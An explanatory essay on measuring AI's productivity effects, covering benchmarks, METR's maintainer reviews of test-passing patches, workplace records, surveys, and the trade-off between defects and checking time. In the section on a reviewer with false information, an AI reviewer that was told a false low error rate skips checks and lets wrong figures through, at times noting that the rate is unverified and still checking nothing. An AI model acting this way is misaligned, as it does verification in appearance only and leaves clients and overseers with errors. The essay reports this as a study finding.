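| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o is by far the fastest of the four models on model time alone, but it is the only one that would slow an expert down. Model time ranks the four in exactly the opposite order to the other two measures of speed. A single try saves time only if it spares the expert more time than the draft and its review take, which requires a win rate of at least 113.5/404, or 28%. GPT-4o is well below this threshold, and o4-mini is barely above it.

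The figure of 1.12 may be too pessimistic. An expert would rarely throw away a nearly finished draft and start again, and many of the drafts that lost were still usable. *Counting the Bandages* therefore works out the opposite extreme, in which every draft is either fine or takes no time to fix. The expert still has to read it:

$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109} \approx 3.6$$

The speed-up is between 1.12 and 3.6, a time saving of 11% to 72%. Even a perfect model that wrote its drafts instantly would only raise the upper limit to 3.7, because the review alone takes 27% of the expert's time. To go beyond that, the expert has to review faster or stop reviewing some drafts, and whether that is wise depends on how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

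The calculation uses grading time as a proxy for review time, but ranking deliverables is a different task from checking one before sending it to a client. The 404-minute figure is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about 5. The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing the request and, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the harm from catastrophic mistakes. It omits the review that a human colleague's work would normally get, too, which makes AI look slower by comparison than it is.

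Newer models should have higher win rates. If experts preferred 80% of a model's drafts and everything else stayed the same, the one-try figure would rise to about 2.1. But newer models don't always finish in a few minutes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer. The delay matters little if the expert can do other work in the meantime, unless the client is waiting.

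These figures combine separate measurements of the expert, the grader and the model with assumptions about how the expert would use the draft. None of them comes from timing an expert working with GPT-5.

### Passing the tests and being fit to use

In GDPval, people judge whether a piece of work is good. Many software benchmarks use automatic tests instead, as Peng and colleagues did in their Copilot trial. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, consists of 500 problems that users and developers reported in open-source projects. An AI system writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch, and a program runs tests to see whether the patch works.

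METR (2026) checked how well these tests predict whether a project could use the code. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, and gave them 296 patches from five AI models to review as they would any other contribution. Nearly all had passed the automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

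The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which served as a control. Without this control, METR would have blamed the AI for rejections caused by the maintainers' strictness or by the difficulty of judging an old problem out of context. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even on this more generous scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer could fix quickly. Others broke something else in the project or didn't solve the reported problem.

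The tests let a lot of unusable code through, but they seldom seem to reject a patch that works. METR also had the maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a working patch.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that scores from the maintainers rose about ten points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, but most of this difference disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best available when released.

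The result may partly explain METR's own trial in early 2025, in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. The best models at the time could solve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, according to the automatic tests, but many of those apparent solutions may have needed more work before a maintainer would accept them.

### A different question

People who prefer graded tests object to relying on trials because a trial measures a tool and its users together. The slowdown in METR's trial reflects the developers' over-optimism as well as the quality of the models, and a firm with different habits might have got a different result from the same software. A graded test measures what the AI contributes without the effect of users' habits. It also gives results sooner, whereas by the time a trial's results are published, few people may still use the tools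 it tested.

The objection to randomised trials is strongest where AI does the whole task. Epoch looked at enough of the basic charts Fable 5.1 made to see that most were acceptable at the first attempt. It didn't need a randomised trial to decide that Fable 5.1 could make them, and it changed how it worked.

Somebody still has to finish the work on the tasks that remained in Epoch's test. When a draft meets 82% of the requirements, the time it saves depends on how quickly an employee can find and fix the problems with the rest. Epoch's scores don't include that time, and someone would need to measure it to support a claim that AI makes Epoch's researchers faster.

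## The case for workplace records and workers' own reports

After workers have used an AI assistant for a year, their employer's records of closed support tickets, finished code or sales reflect both the time it saved and the many hours they spent finding and fixing its mistakes. Researchers who trust workplace evidence most argue that trials and graded tests miss too much of these effects. Workers need months to learn which jobs to give a new tool, and firms need longer to rearrange work around it. Noy and Zhang's participants used ChatGPT for one short writing task, and METR's trial had sixteen developers, whereas workplace records can cover thousands of people in their normal jobs.

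These researchers can also point to how reluctant people are to give up the tools. According to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), customers pay for more than 30 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. METR struggled to run its follow-up trial because so many developers didn't want to work without AI. People who know their own jobs well presumably have a reason for wanting to keep the tools.

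This demand is evidence that people value the tools, but a firm can't tell from it how much more work gets done. The number of seats depends on what managers buy, and even an "active" user may have barely used the tool. Microsoft's dashboard for firms counts anyone who has taken at least one deliberate action with Copilot in the past 28 days as an active user (*Adoption Telemetry*, 2026). To estimate an effect on work, researchers still need a comparison, which they often get from the order in which a firm hands out a tool.

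### Difference in differences

Firms rarely give a new tool to everyone on the same day. Suppose a company has support centres in Leeds and Cardiff, and Leeds gets an AI assistant in March and Cardiff gets it in September. The table shows how many customer issues the average agent resolves per hour.

| Centre | February | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (assistant from March) | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
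| Cardiff (no assistant yet) | 2.4 | 2.6 | +0.2 |

A manager who looked only at Leeds would credit the assistant with the whole rise of 0.5. But Cardiff improved too, without the assistant, perhaps because customers ask easier questions in summer. A manager who compared the two centres in June would find Leeds slightly behind and might decide that the assistant does harm, although Leeds had been much further behind in February. The method called difference in differences subtracts Cardiff's change from Leeds's:

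$$(2.5 - 2.0) - (2.6 - 2.4) = 0.3$$

On this estimate, Leeds would have reached 2.2 by June without the assistant, so the gain is about 14%.

The figure of 2.2 depends on the assumption, usually called parallel trends, that Leeds would have improved by as much as Cardiff did. Lasting differences between the centres cancel out, so it doesn't matter that Cardiff's agents were better to begin with, but differences that change over those months do matter. For example, the company may have chosen Leeds because it had just hired a lot of trainees there, who would have improved even without the assistant. If their improvement would have raised Leeds's figure by 0.4, the assistant's true effect is only 0.1.

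Researchers usually check whether the two groups' results followed the same trend before the rollout. This check would probably reveal the trainees' improvement if it had been under way since the previous autumn, but it can't reveal the effect of something that began in March, such as a new manager in Leeds. The method also assumes that the tool affects only the people who have it. If agents in Leeds emailed the assistant's best answers to friends in Cardiff, Cardiff's results would improve too, and the estimate of the tool's effect would be too low.

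With a dozen centres starting on different dates, researchers can repeat the comparison each time another centre gets the assistant. It is safer to compare that centre with those still waiting than with those already using the assistant. If agents in Leeds are still getting better at using it when Cardiff receives it in September, subtracting their progress from Cardiff's would hide part of Cardiff's gain.

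### Customer support

The best-known study of this kind, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed the staggered rollout of an AI assistant to customer-support staff. It covered 5,172 agents, according to *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026). *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average, with smaller gains for highly skilled agents. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) notes that experiments with chatbots also consistently find larger gains for people with less expertise in their occupation.

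A company whose agents are mostly veterans shouldn't expect a 14% gain in issues resolved per hour, and one that hires new agents every month might get more. Issues resolved per hour is a better measure than most, because resolving issues is a support agent's job. But agents can also raise it by rushing customers, so a firm should check whether the same customers contact support again.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba that measured response times and repeat contacts, with separate results for each fifth of the company's customer-service agents. Using an AI assistant cut response times by about 12% in one fifth but lengthened them by about 9% in another, where customers also made repeat contact more often.

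### Danish surveys and payroll records

A lawyer's or a teacher's output is harder to count than a support agent's. Humlum and Vestergaard instead used earnings and hours, which the Danish authorities record every month for every job in the country. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accounting, software development and teaching. About 25,000 people gave usable answers in late 2023, and about as many in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard then matched each person's answers to their payroll records up to December 2024.

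Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it didn't. But they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused the gap. A difference-in-differences comparison, which removes this earlier gap, gives estimated effects close to zero for both earnings and hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. They are also near zero for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

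One explanation is that these workers were wrong about the time they saved. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is the full explanation, partly because the workers also said that chatbots hadn't changed their pay. Another explanation is that the workers did save time but used it to do more work for the same salary. Some 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job. Chatbots also create work, even for people who don't use them. Among teachers who hadn't used a chatbot, 10% reported new tasks because of AI, mostly dealing with students who had used one.

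The average saving was also small, at 3% of working time according to Rowe (2025), *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay*, which took the figure from an earlier version of the paper. If employers had raised users' pay by the full 3%, the rise would have been just about detectable in the payroll records, but a rise of half that would have been too small to distinguish from zero. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence against any claim that chatbots had transformed pay or working hours by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence on whether they made particular tasks faster, and it predates most of the agents that people use now.

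The comparison would also miss anything that changed users' and non-users' pay equally. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by following the eleven occupations as a whole, and found that their share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed at about 20%.

Chatbot users and non-users did differ on one outcome in the records. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had changed occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard see this as reassurance that their method can detect an effect when there is one. The direction of cause is less clear, since chatbots may help people move into unfamiliar work, but people may also turn to chatbots because they are new to an occupation.

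### What activity logs can show

Payroll records may be too far removed from daily work to show a modest saving, but software logs are much closer to it. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* describes a Microsoft Research study that applied difference in differences to Microsoft 365 usage logs. Among heavy users, adopting AI was associated with 21.2% more actions in productivity applications and 7.1% more in communication applications.

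"Heavy" here means more than 100 uses in 20 weeks, or about one per working day. It is hard to know whether 21% more actions is an improvement, because a poor draft that needs forty corrections could generate more actions than a good one that needs two. Workers also choose when to become heavy users. Someone who starts relying on Copilot in the month she begins a big report would have been busier in Word that month anyway.

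*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) solved the second problem by combining the logs with random assignment. The study covered 7,137 employees at 66 large firms, half of whom received Copilot for six months. Access to Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. It made no significant difference to time in meetings, which a worker can't shorten alone.

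The abstract gives more prominence to a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues got from 1.3 to 3.6 hours by attributing the whole effect of access to these regular users. If occasional users saved some time too, 3.6 hours is too high. The paper's 2026 revision, summarised in Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, covers the same experiment and gives a saving of about two hours for everyone who used the tool in the second half of the trial, and 1.4 hours for everyone with access.

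Dillon and colleagues couldn't see the content of any work, so they don't know whether the emails were as good or what people did with the extra hour or two. They found that the best predictor of how much people used Copilot was the firm they worked for. The average worker with access used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. One company's records may therefore not apply to another, even when the staff do similar work.

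Software companies can get closer to measuring output by counting pull requests. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) studied 16,223 of their fellow engineers at Microsoft over 43 weeks. They compared each engineer's output in different weeks, so differences in skill between engineers don't affect the result. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it.

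Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that weeks of heavy Copilot use may just be busy weeks. They adjusted for how much development effort each engineer put in, and ran seven further checks, including whether engineers were splitting work into smaller requests or choosing easier tasks. Some doubt remains, because an engineer may both use Copilot more and finish more in a week when her tasks are clear and well specified, and a measure of effort won't capture that clarity. Cui and colleagues used a random offer of Copilot at Microsoft to estimate a gain of 27%, but with an older version of the tool and a wide margin of error, so the two studies may not conflict.

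*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of another company, shows how much such estimates can depend on the adjustments. It follows developers at a firm with a mandate to double output. When a developer adopted AI, monthly pull requests immediately rose by about 36%, or only about 15% after adjusting for changes that affected everyone at the firm in the same months. Developers were also active on more days than before, which accounts for roughly half of that 15%, so the immediate gain in pull requests per active day was around 7%. This may be slightly too low, since a developer who submits more code will leave traces on more days even without working longer. But a firm that announced 36% would be counting a good deal of extra working time as a benefit of AI. Pull requests also don't measure how much of the extra code reached customers.

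### The firm that required 200 queries a month

Some companies track how much their staff use AI instead of measuring output. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that turned this measure into a target. The company had built an assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records, but only 15% of eligible employees tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 of the eligible employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, and threatened repeat offenders with a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

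By the end of June 2025, three months later, 59% had used the assistant. Gong and colleagues could also read the queries, which showed problems that the adoption figure hid. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use more than doubled in the last days of each month. About 31% of queries either exactly repeated the employee's own earlier ones or had nothing to do with work.

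After complaints that 200 was too many, headquarters lowered the target to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others followed later, and fifteen still enforced the old target in December. This gave the researchers a staggered rollout whose timing had little to do with how well each branch was doing. Before the change, branches that switched early and late had looked similar, and their staff had followed similar trends.

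The lower target cut the average employee's use by about 29 queries a month, or 30%. Of these, 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which is indistinguishable from zero. Monthly sales per salesperson, the outcome the company cared about, rose by 7%. The size of that rise is uncertain, because Gong and colleagues had sales figures for only eight branches and the standard error implies a range from about 1% to 14%. They also can't tell whether salespeople sold more because they wasted less time on queries or because they used the assistant better.

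The mandate got people to try the tool, and some presumably found a use for it. The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it can't show whether the assistant itself raised sales.

### Speed and value

Workers can report what they worked on and how much it mattered, which no log records. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that the tasks they did with AI would have taken three times as long without it. But when METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

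The two answers can differ a great deal because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. Take a researcher with a 40-hour week, in the spirit of an example METR gives. AI makes no difference to 36 of her hours. In the other four, she has an agent build an interactive website for her data that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, this week's tasks would have taken

$$36 + 120 = 156 \text{ hours}$$

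so she can truthfully report that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on that website. Without AI, she would have put the four hours into her ordinary work. If the website is worth as much to her team as eight hours of that work, the value of her week has gone up by a factor of 44/40, or 1.1. If it is worth only two hours, the factor is 38/40, and she has produced slightly less of value than she would have without AI.

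Speed can also mean different things. AI didn't make her faster at the tasks she would have done anyway. The figure of 3.9 comes from counting the time the website would have taken by hand. METR suspects that people answering AI companies' internal surveys count their work the same way, and so overstate how much AI speeds up research. Measuring speed can also understate the benefit, when AI makes possible a valuable project that nobody could have attempted before.

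Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to measure. METR asked respondents about it in three ways: how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire as replacements, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

### Whether to believe the answers

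METR gives some reasons to take the survey seriously. Answers to the different value questions correlated moderately, and METR had to remove only ten people for badly inconsistent or impossible answers. The trend is also plausible. On one question, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but some of the difference could come from improvements in the tools, since most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys are more recent.

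The consistency checks cannot catch every error, because someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of her work can give consistent answers to all three questions. Unlike METR's early-2025 trial, which exposed the developers' misjudgement, the survey had no timed work to check the answers against. The wording also affected the answers more than METR expected. The question about months and the one about the fraction of value should have produced equivalent answers, but the answers differed meaningfully.

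METR examined the seven people who reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two value questions. Two had published the work, and METR was confident that both were overstating their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

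METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR's best guess, which it holds weakly, is that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their answers towards the truth. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs. If the first explanation is right, other respondents overstated their gains. If the staff overcorrected, that is still a problem for surveys, because what people have read about AI is affecting what they report about their own work.

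The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains from AI, because these people may judge the gains more soberly than those using the tools.

Workers' reports may be more reliable on simpler questions, such as which tasks they used AI for, because they only have to remember what they did, not guess how they would have worked without AI. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) covers a Copilot pilot at an American state transport department. Beforehand, staff expected to use Copilot for a wide range of tasks. After the pilot, those who had become less keen on it reported using it for fewer kinds of task than they had expected.

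### What people would give up to keep AI

METR also asked respondents how much salary they would give up to avoid losing AI for a month, and the median was 29% of that month's salary. This roughly fits the large gains they reported, but METR considers it weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, some offered more than they earn, and METR used an AI model to estimate most people's salaries from their employer and location. An employee's offer is also a strange measure of output, because most of the benefit of extra output goes to the employer. METR suggests that future surveys make the question real by taking away some respondents' AI access for a month, and also ask employers what they would pay to prevent such a loss.

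From 12 June to 1 July 2026, an American export-control directive left every customer without Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), whose title is its conclusion, treats the suspension as a natural experiment. It compares the share of pull requests that projects accepted from developers who had been using Fable 5 with the share accepted from developers who never had, before, during and after the suspension. The developers didn't choose when to lose the model, so the busy-weeks objection is much weaker here. The study still assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Fable 5's users could also fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a standard coding benchmark, so the suspension shows how much they needed the better model but provides little evidence of how they would have managed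 without AI.

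## Which outcomes to measure: time, correctness, quality and review burden

Many studies of AI-assisted work count minutes per task or pieces of work per week. Workers can improve either number by checking less. Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, illustrates this in *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026) with two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst's measured time saving is 28 minutes larger, but that brief goes out with the two wrong figures, which somebody will have to deal with later.

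*For the record*, a review of voice software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft. A clinician who skipped this editing would look 4.5 minutes faster per note in a study that measured only time.

### What a defect may cost

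Lijo's remedy is to measure time and errors together, on the final deliverable. Let $T_A$ be the time a worker takes with AI and $T_B$ the time without it, both running from receiving the task to handing over the work. Time saved is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{E[T_A]}{E[T_B]}$$

where $E$ means the average over tasks. If reports take 60 minutes on average without AI and 42 minutes with it, time saved is 30%. METR's slowdown of 19% came from averaging the logarithms of the times. When Lijo compared the average times themselves, with the same correction for forecast difficulty, the slowdown was 24%, which is a time saved of −24%.

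Excess defects are the difference between the defect rates of the two groups:

$$\delta = P(\text{defect with AI}) - P(\text{defect without AI})$$

A defect is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation. The number of defects a tool adds can be negative, because the tool may catch mistakes that workers would have made on their own.

A tool that saves time without adding defects is plainly an improvement, and one that costs time and adds defects is plainly a bad buy. The harder case is a tool that saves time but lets more defects through. Suppose each of those defects later costs somebody $c$ minutes. The average task then saves $\tau E[T_B]$ minutes at first and loses $\delta c$ minutes afterwards, so the net saving is $\tau E[T_B] - \delta c$. This is zero when $c$ equals

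$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau E[T_B]}{\delta}$$

which is the break-even defect cost.

In the example above, the tool saves 18 minutes per report. If 5% of reports have a defect without AI and 8% with it, then over a hundred reports the firm saves 1,800 minutes but has three more defects to fix. It breaks even if each extra defect takes 600 minutes to fix (1,800/3). At four hours per defect, the firm still saves 1,080 minutes overall, but at 40 hours it loses 5,400.

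The rule reverses for a tool that slows work but reduces defects. If the tool adds six minutes per report and prevents two defects per hundred reports, using it is justified only if preventing a defect is worth more than 300 minutes of work.

This is only bookkeeping, so none of it depends on Lijo's authority. Lijo says the idea is borrowed from health economists, who divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings and compare the result with what a health service is willing to pay. Lijo's version uses minutes instead of money and defects instead of health.

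Defects are rare, so excess defects are much harder to estimate than time saved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 8%, a trial needs a little over a thousand deliverables in each group. With 200 in each, a trial that found exactly this rise would have a 95% interval from about two fewer defects per hundred deliverables to about eight more. The time saved could be cancelled out if each extra defect took up as little as 230 minutes, or there might be no extra defects at all. The researchers would probably report "no significant difference in errors", which wouldn't mean that the tool was safe.

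### Auditing the finished work

An auditor checking for defects may look harder at AI-assisted reports if they expect AI to make things up, or go easy on them if they are enthusiastic about AI. In a blind audit, researchers remove names and traces of the software, put every report in the same format and mix the two groups before the auditor sees them. The researchers should also give the auditor a written definition of a defect that they settled on before seeing any results.

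In medicine, the systematic review *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that trials probably overstate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing the outcome know who received it. This bias seems to be worse where assessors use judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports one study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes in which unblinded assessment exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds by about 36% (interval 4% to 57%). When researchers analysed subjective and objective outcomes together, the bias was negligible. An auditor who checks a profit figure against a published account probably needs blinding less than one who judges whether an argument is persuasive.

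Blind auditors still miss defects. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. If an audit finds only half the defects in each group, true defect rates of 5% and 8% appear as 2.5% and 4%. The excess falls from 3 to 1.5 per hundred, and the break-even time per extra defect rises from 600 to 1,200 minutes, which makes the tool look better than it is.

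Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the errors. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal work, explains why omissions are hard to catch. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist. But a draft contains no sign of a relevant case that the AI missed, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

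An audit could be biased in favour of AI if the tool shifts defects towards kinds that auditors tend to miss. Suppose 8% of reports in each group have a defect, either an omission or a wrong figure. Omissions make up three-quarters of the defects with AI and one-quarter without it. An auditor who catches every wrong figure but no omissions will find defects in 2% of the AI-assisted reports and 6% of the others, and wrongly conclude that the tool prevents four defects per hundred reports.

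Using an AI system as the auditor may make this worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI judges of clinical notes have particular trouble with omissions. It also cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, but caught omissions about as often as other errors. Researchers can check an audit by planting known defects of each kind and counting how many the auditor finds, although planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones. An independent expert could also do a sample of the tasks from scratch and compare the results.

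### Correct work and good work

Correctness is separate from quality in the wider sense, since a report can have no wrong figures and still be badly organised. Work is correct if it matches something an auditor can check, such as a source, a known answer or a working test. Quality is a matter of degree, and graders have to judge it. They can rate each piece on a scale, as Noy and Zhang's graders did, or choose the better of two unlabelled pieces, as GDPval's experts did. Either way, having more than one grader per piece lets researchers see how much the grade depends on the grader.

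It also helps to score each aspect of quality separately. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 stays at a Dutch academic hospital. Each stay had one summary by a physician and one by an AI system, and clinicians scored them without knowing which was which. Both kinds of summary scored 14 out of 15 in total, but the AI summaries were less complete (4.5 out of 5, against 5) and more concise (5, against 4.5). These differences cancel out in the total, although a missing drug matters more to the next doctor than a wordy paragraph. The reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

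Some researchers measure quality by how much editing a text needs. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. This is a good result for the AI, but the percentage of text changed doesn't measure how long the editing took. An editor might delete a clumsy paragraph in ten seconds but need ten minutes to establish that a dose should be 5 milligrams instead of 50.

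### How much checking is worthwhile

Checking has a cost too, and a worker who checked every draft for hours would lose whatever time the AI had saved. Lijo estimates the right amount with a model from search theory, a field that grew out of work for the US Navy in the 1940s. The model treats a defect as something hidden in the draft, which a steady search has the same chance of finding in every minute until it turns up. The best checking time is

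$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

where $q$ is the share of drafts with a defect and $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The threshold $q^\dagger$ is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the trouble. To calculate it, divide $\kappa$ by the minutes that catching a defect saves.

Suppose a defect takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets out. Catching it saves 590 minutes, so the worker should keep checking until the share of drafts with a defect falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. After that, another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average. She should check each draft for about twelve minutes if 10% of them start with a defect, but for less than a minute if only 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still has a defect.

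So for this worker, a better AI model speeds up the work but doesn't lower the defect rate, because she responds by checking less. The rate falls only when the model becomes so reliable that she doesn't need to check at all. A firm that wants fewer defects before then could make them easier to find, for instance by having the AI link each figure to its source.

The model also shows why measuring only the time spent on a task can make too much trust in the AI look beneficial. If the worker believes that 1% of drafts have a defect when 10% do, she saves about twelve minutes per draft, but 8.5% of her finished work has a defect. At 600 minutes per defect, the additional defects add about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. Trusting the AI too little by the same factor would lose only about seven minutes per draft.

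A worker may also have good reasons of her own to check too little. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who weigh their own interests, which may differ from their employer's. In Lijo's example, a worker who personally bears only 60 of the 600 minutes would find it rational not to check a draft with a 10% chance of a defect. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in how reliably two workers can check may lead one to check carefully and the other to hand the job to the AI, in which case the firm's average may describe neither worker.

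A firm that wants to stop checking drafts has to show that their error rate is below its threshold. For a threshold of 0.85% and 95% confidence, that takes 352 audited drafts with no defects. A benchmark score can't replace this audit, because the firm needs the error rate on its own kind of task.

The exact numbers depend on how we assume people find defects, and the formula changes if defects are easy to find at first and then much harder. But we should still expect over-trust to make work faster and worse for any pattern of search, as long as people decide how long to check by weighing the time it takes against the harm from missed defects.

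### A reviewer with false information

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, because it is easy to control what an AI reviewer knows about the drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs that each contained nine figures from companies' quarterly filings. It could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

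In the main comparison, Lijo planted one wrong figure in 30% of 40 drafts. No wrong figure got through when Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. When Lijo gave it a false rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs (95% interval 10% to 35%). Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

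The reviewer still recognised errors as well as before, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check was even sensible, since it would lose 18 minutes on average and a full check would take 27. The harm came from the 3% figure being false. In another version, Lijo added a warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified, but wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews in that version, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

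The model was wrong in one prediction, that the reviewer would check a little more as the error rate rose. In almost every review, the reviewer looked up either all nine lines or none.

This small experiment used one AI reviewer, one kind of brief and planted errors, and the reviewer's instructions stated the costs. It gives no direct evidence about people, although consultants in an earlier trial were also faster and more often wrong with AI on one task. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run, but recorded them in the project's own files instead of an outside registry. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review its work cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and brought no gain.

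### When somebody else does the checking

Lijo's definition of time saved covers only the time before the work is handed over. In many jobs a colleague then has to review the work, and the author may save time partly by leaving more work for the colleague. Developers in METR's trial reported the time they spent on changes after review. According to Lijo's re-analysis, this was 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. METR's outcome didn't include the reviewers' own time.

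In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software through more of its stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the change about five to seven months after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that write and edit code alongside the developer.

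| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Autonomous agents add still more. With all three kinds of tool, commits rise by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. A company that advertised the 180% increase would be counting code that may not have reached users.

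Demirer and colleagues suggest that people slow down the later stages, because somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide to publish it. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model matched the data best when that output and human effort were poor substitutes, so that extra code without extra human effort added little. But they didn't time any reviews, and other explanations could account for part of the pattern. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the first rows of the table. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain.

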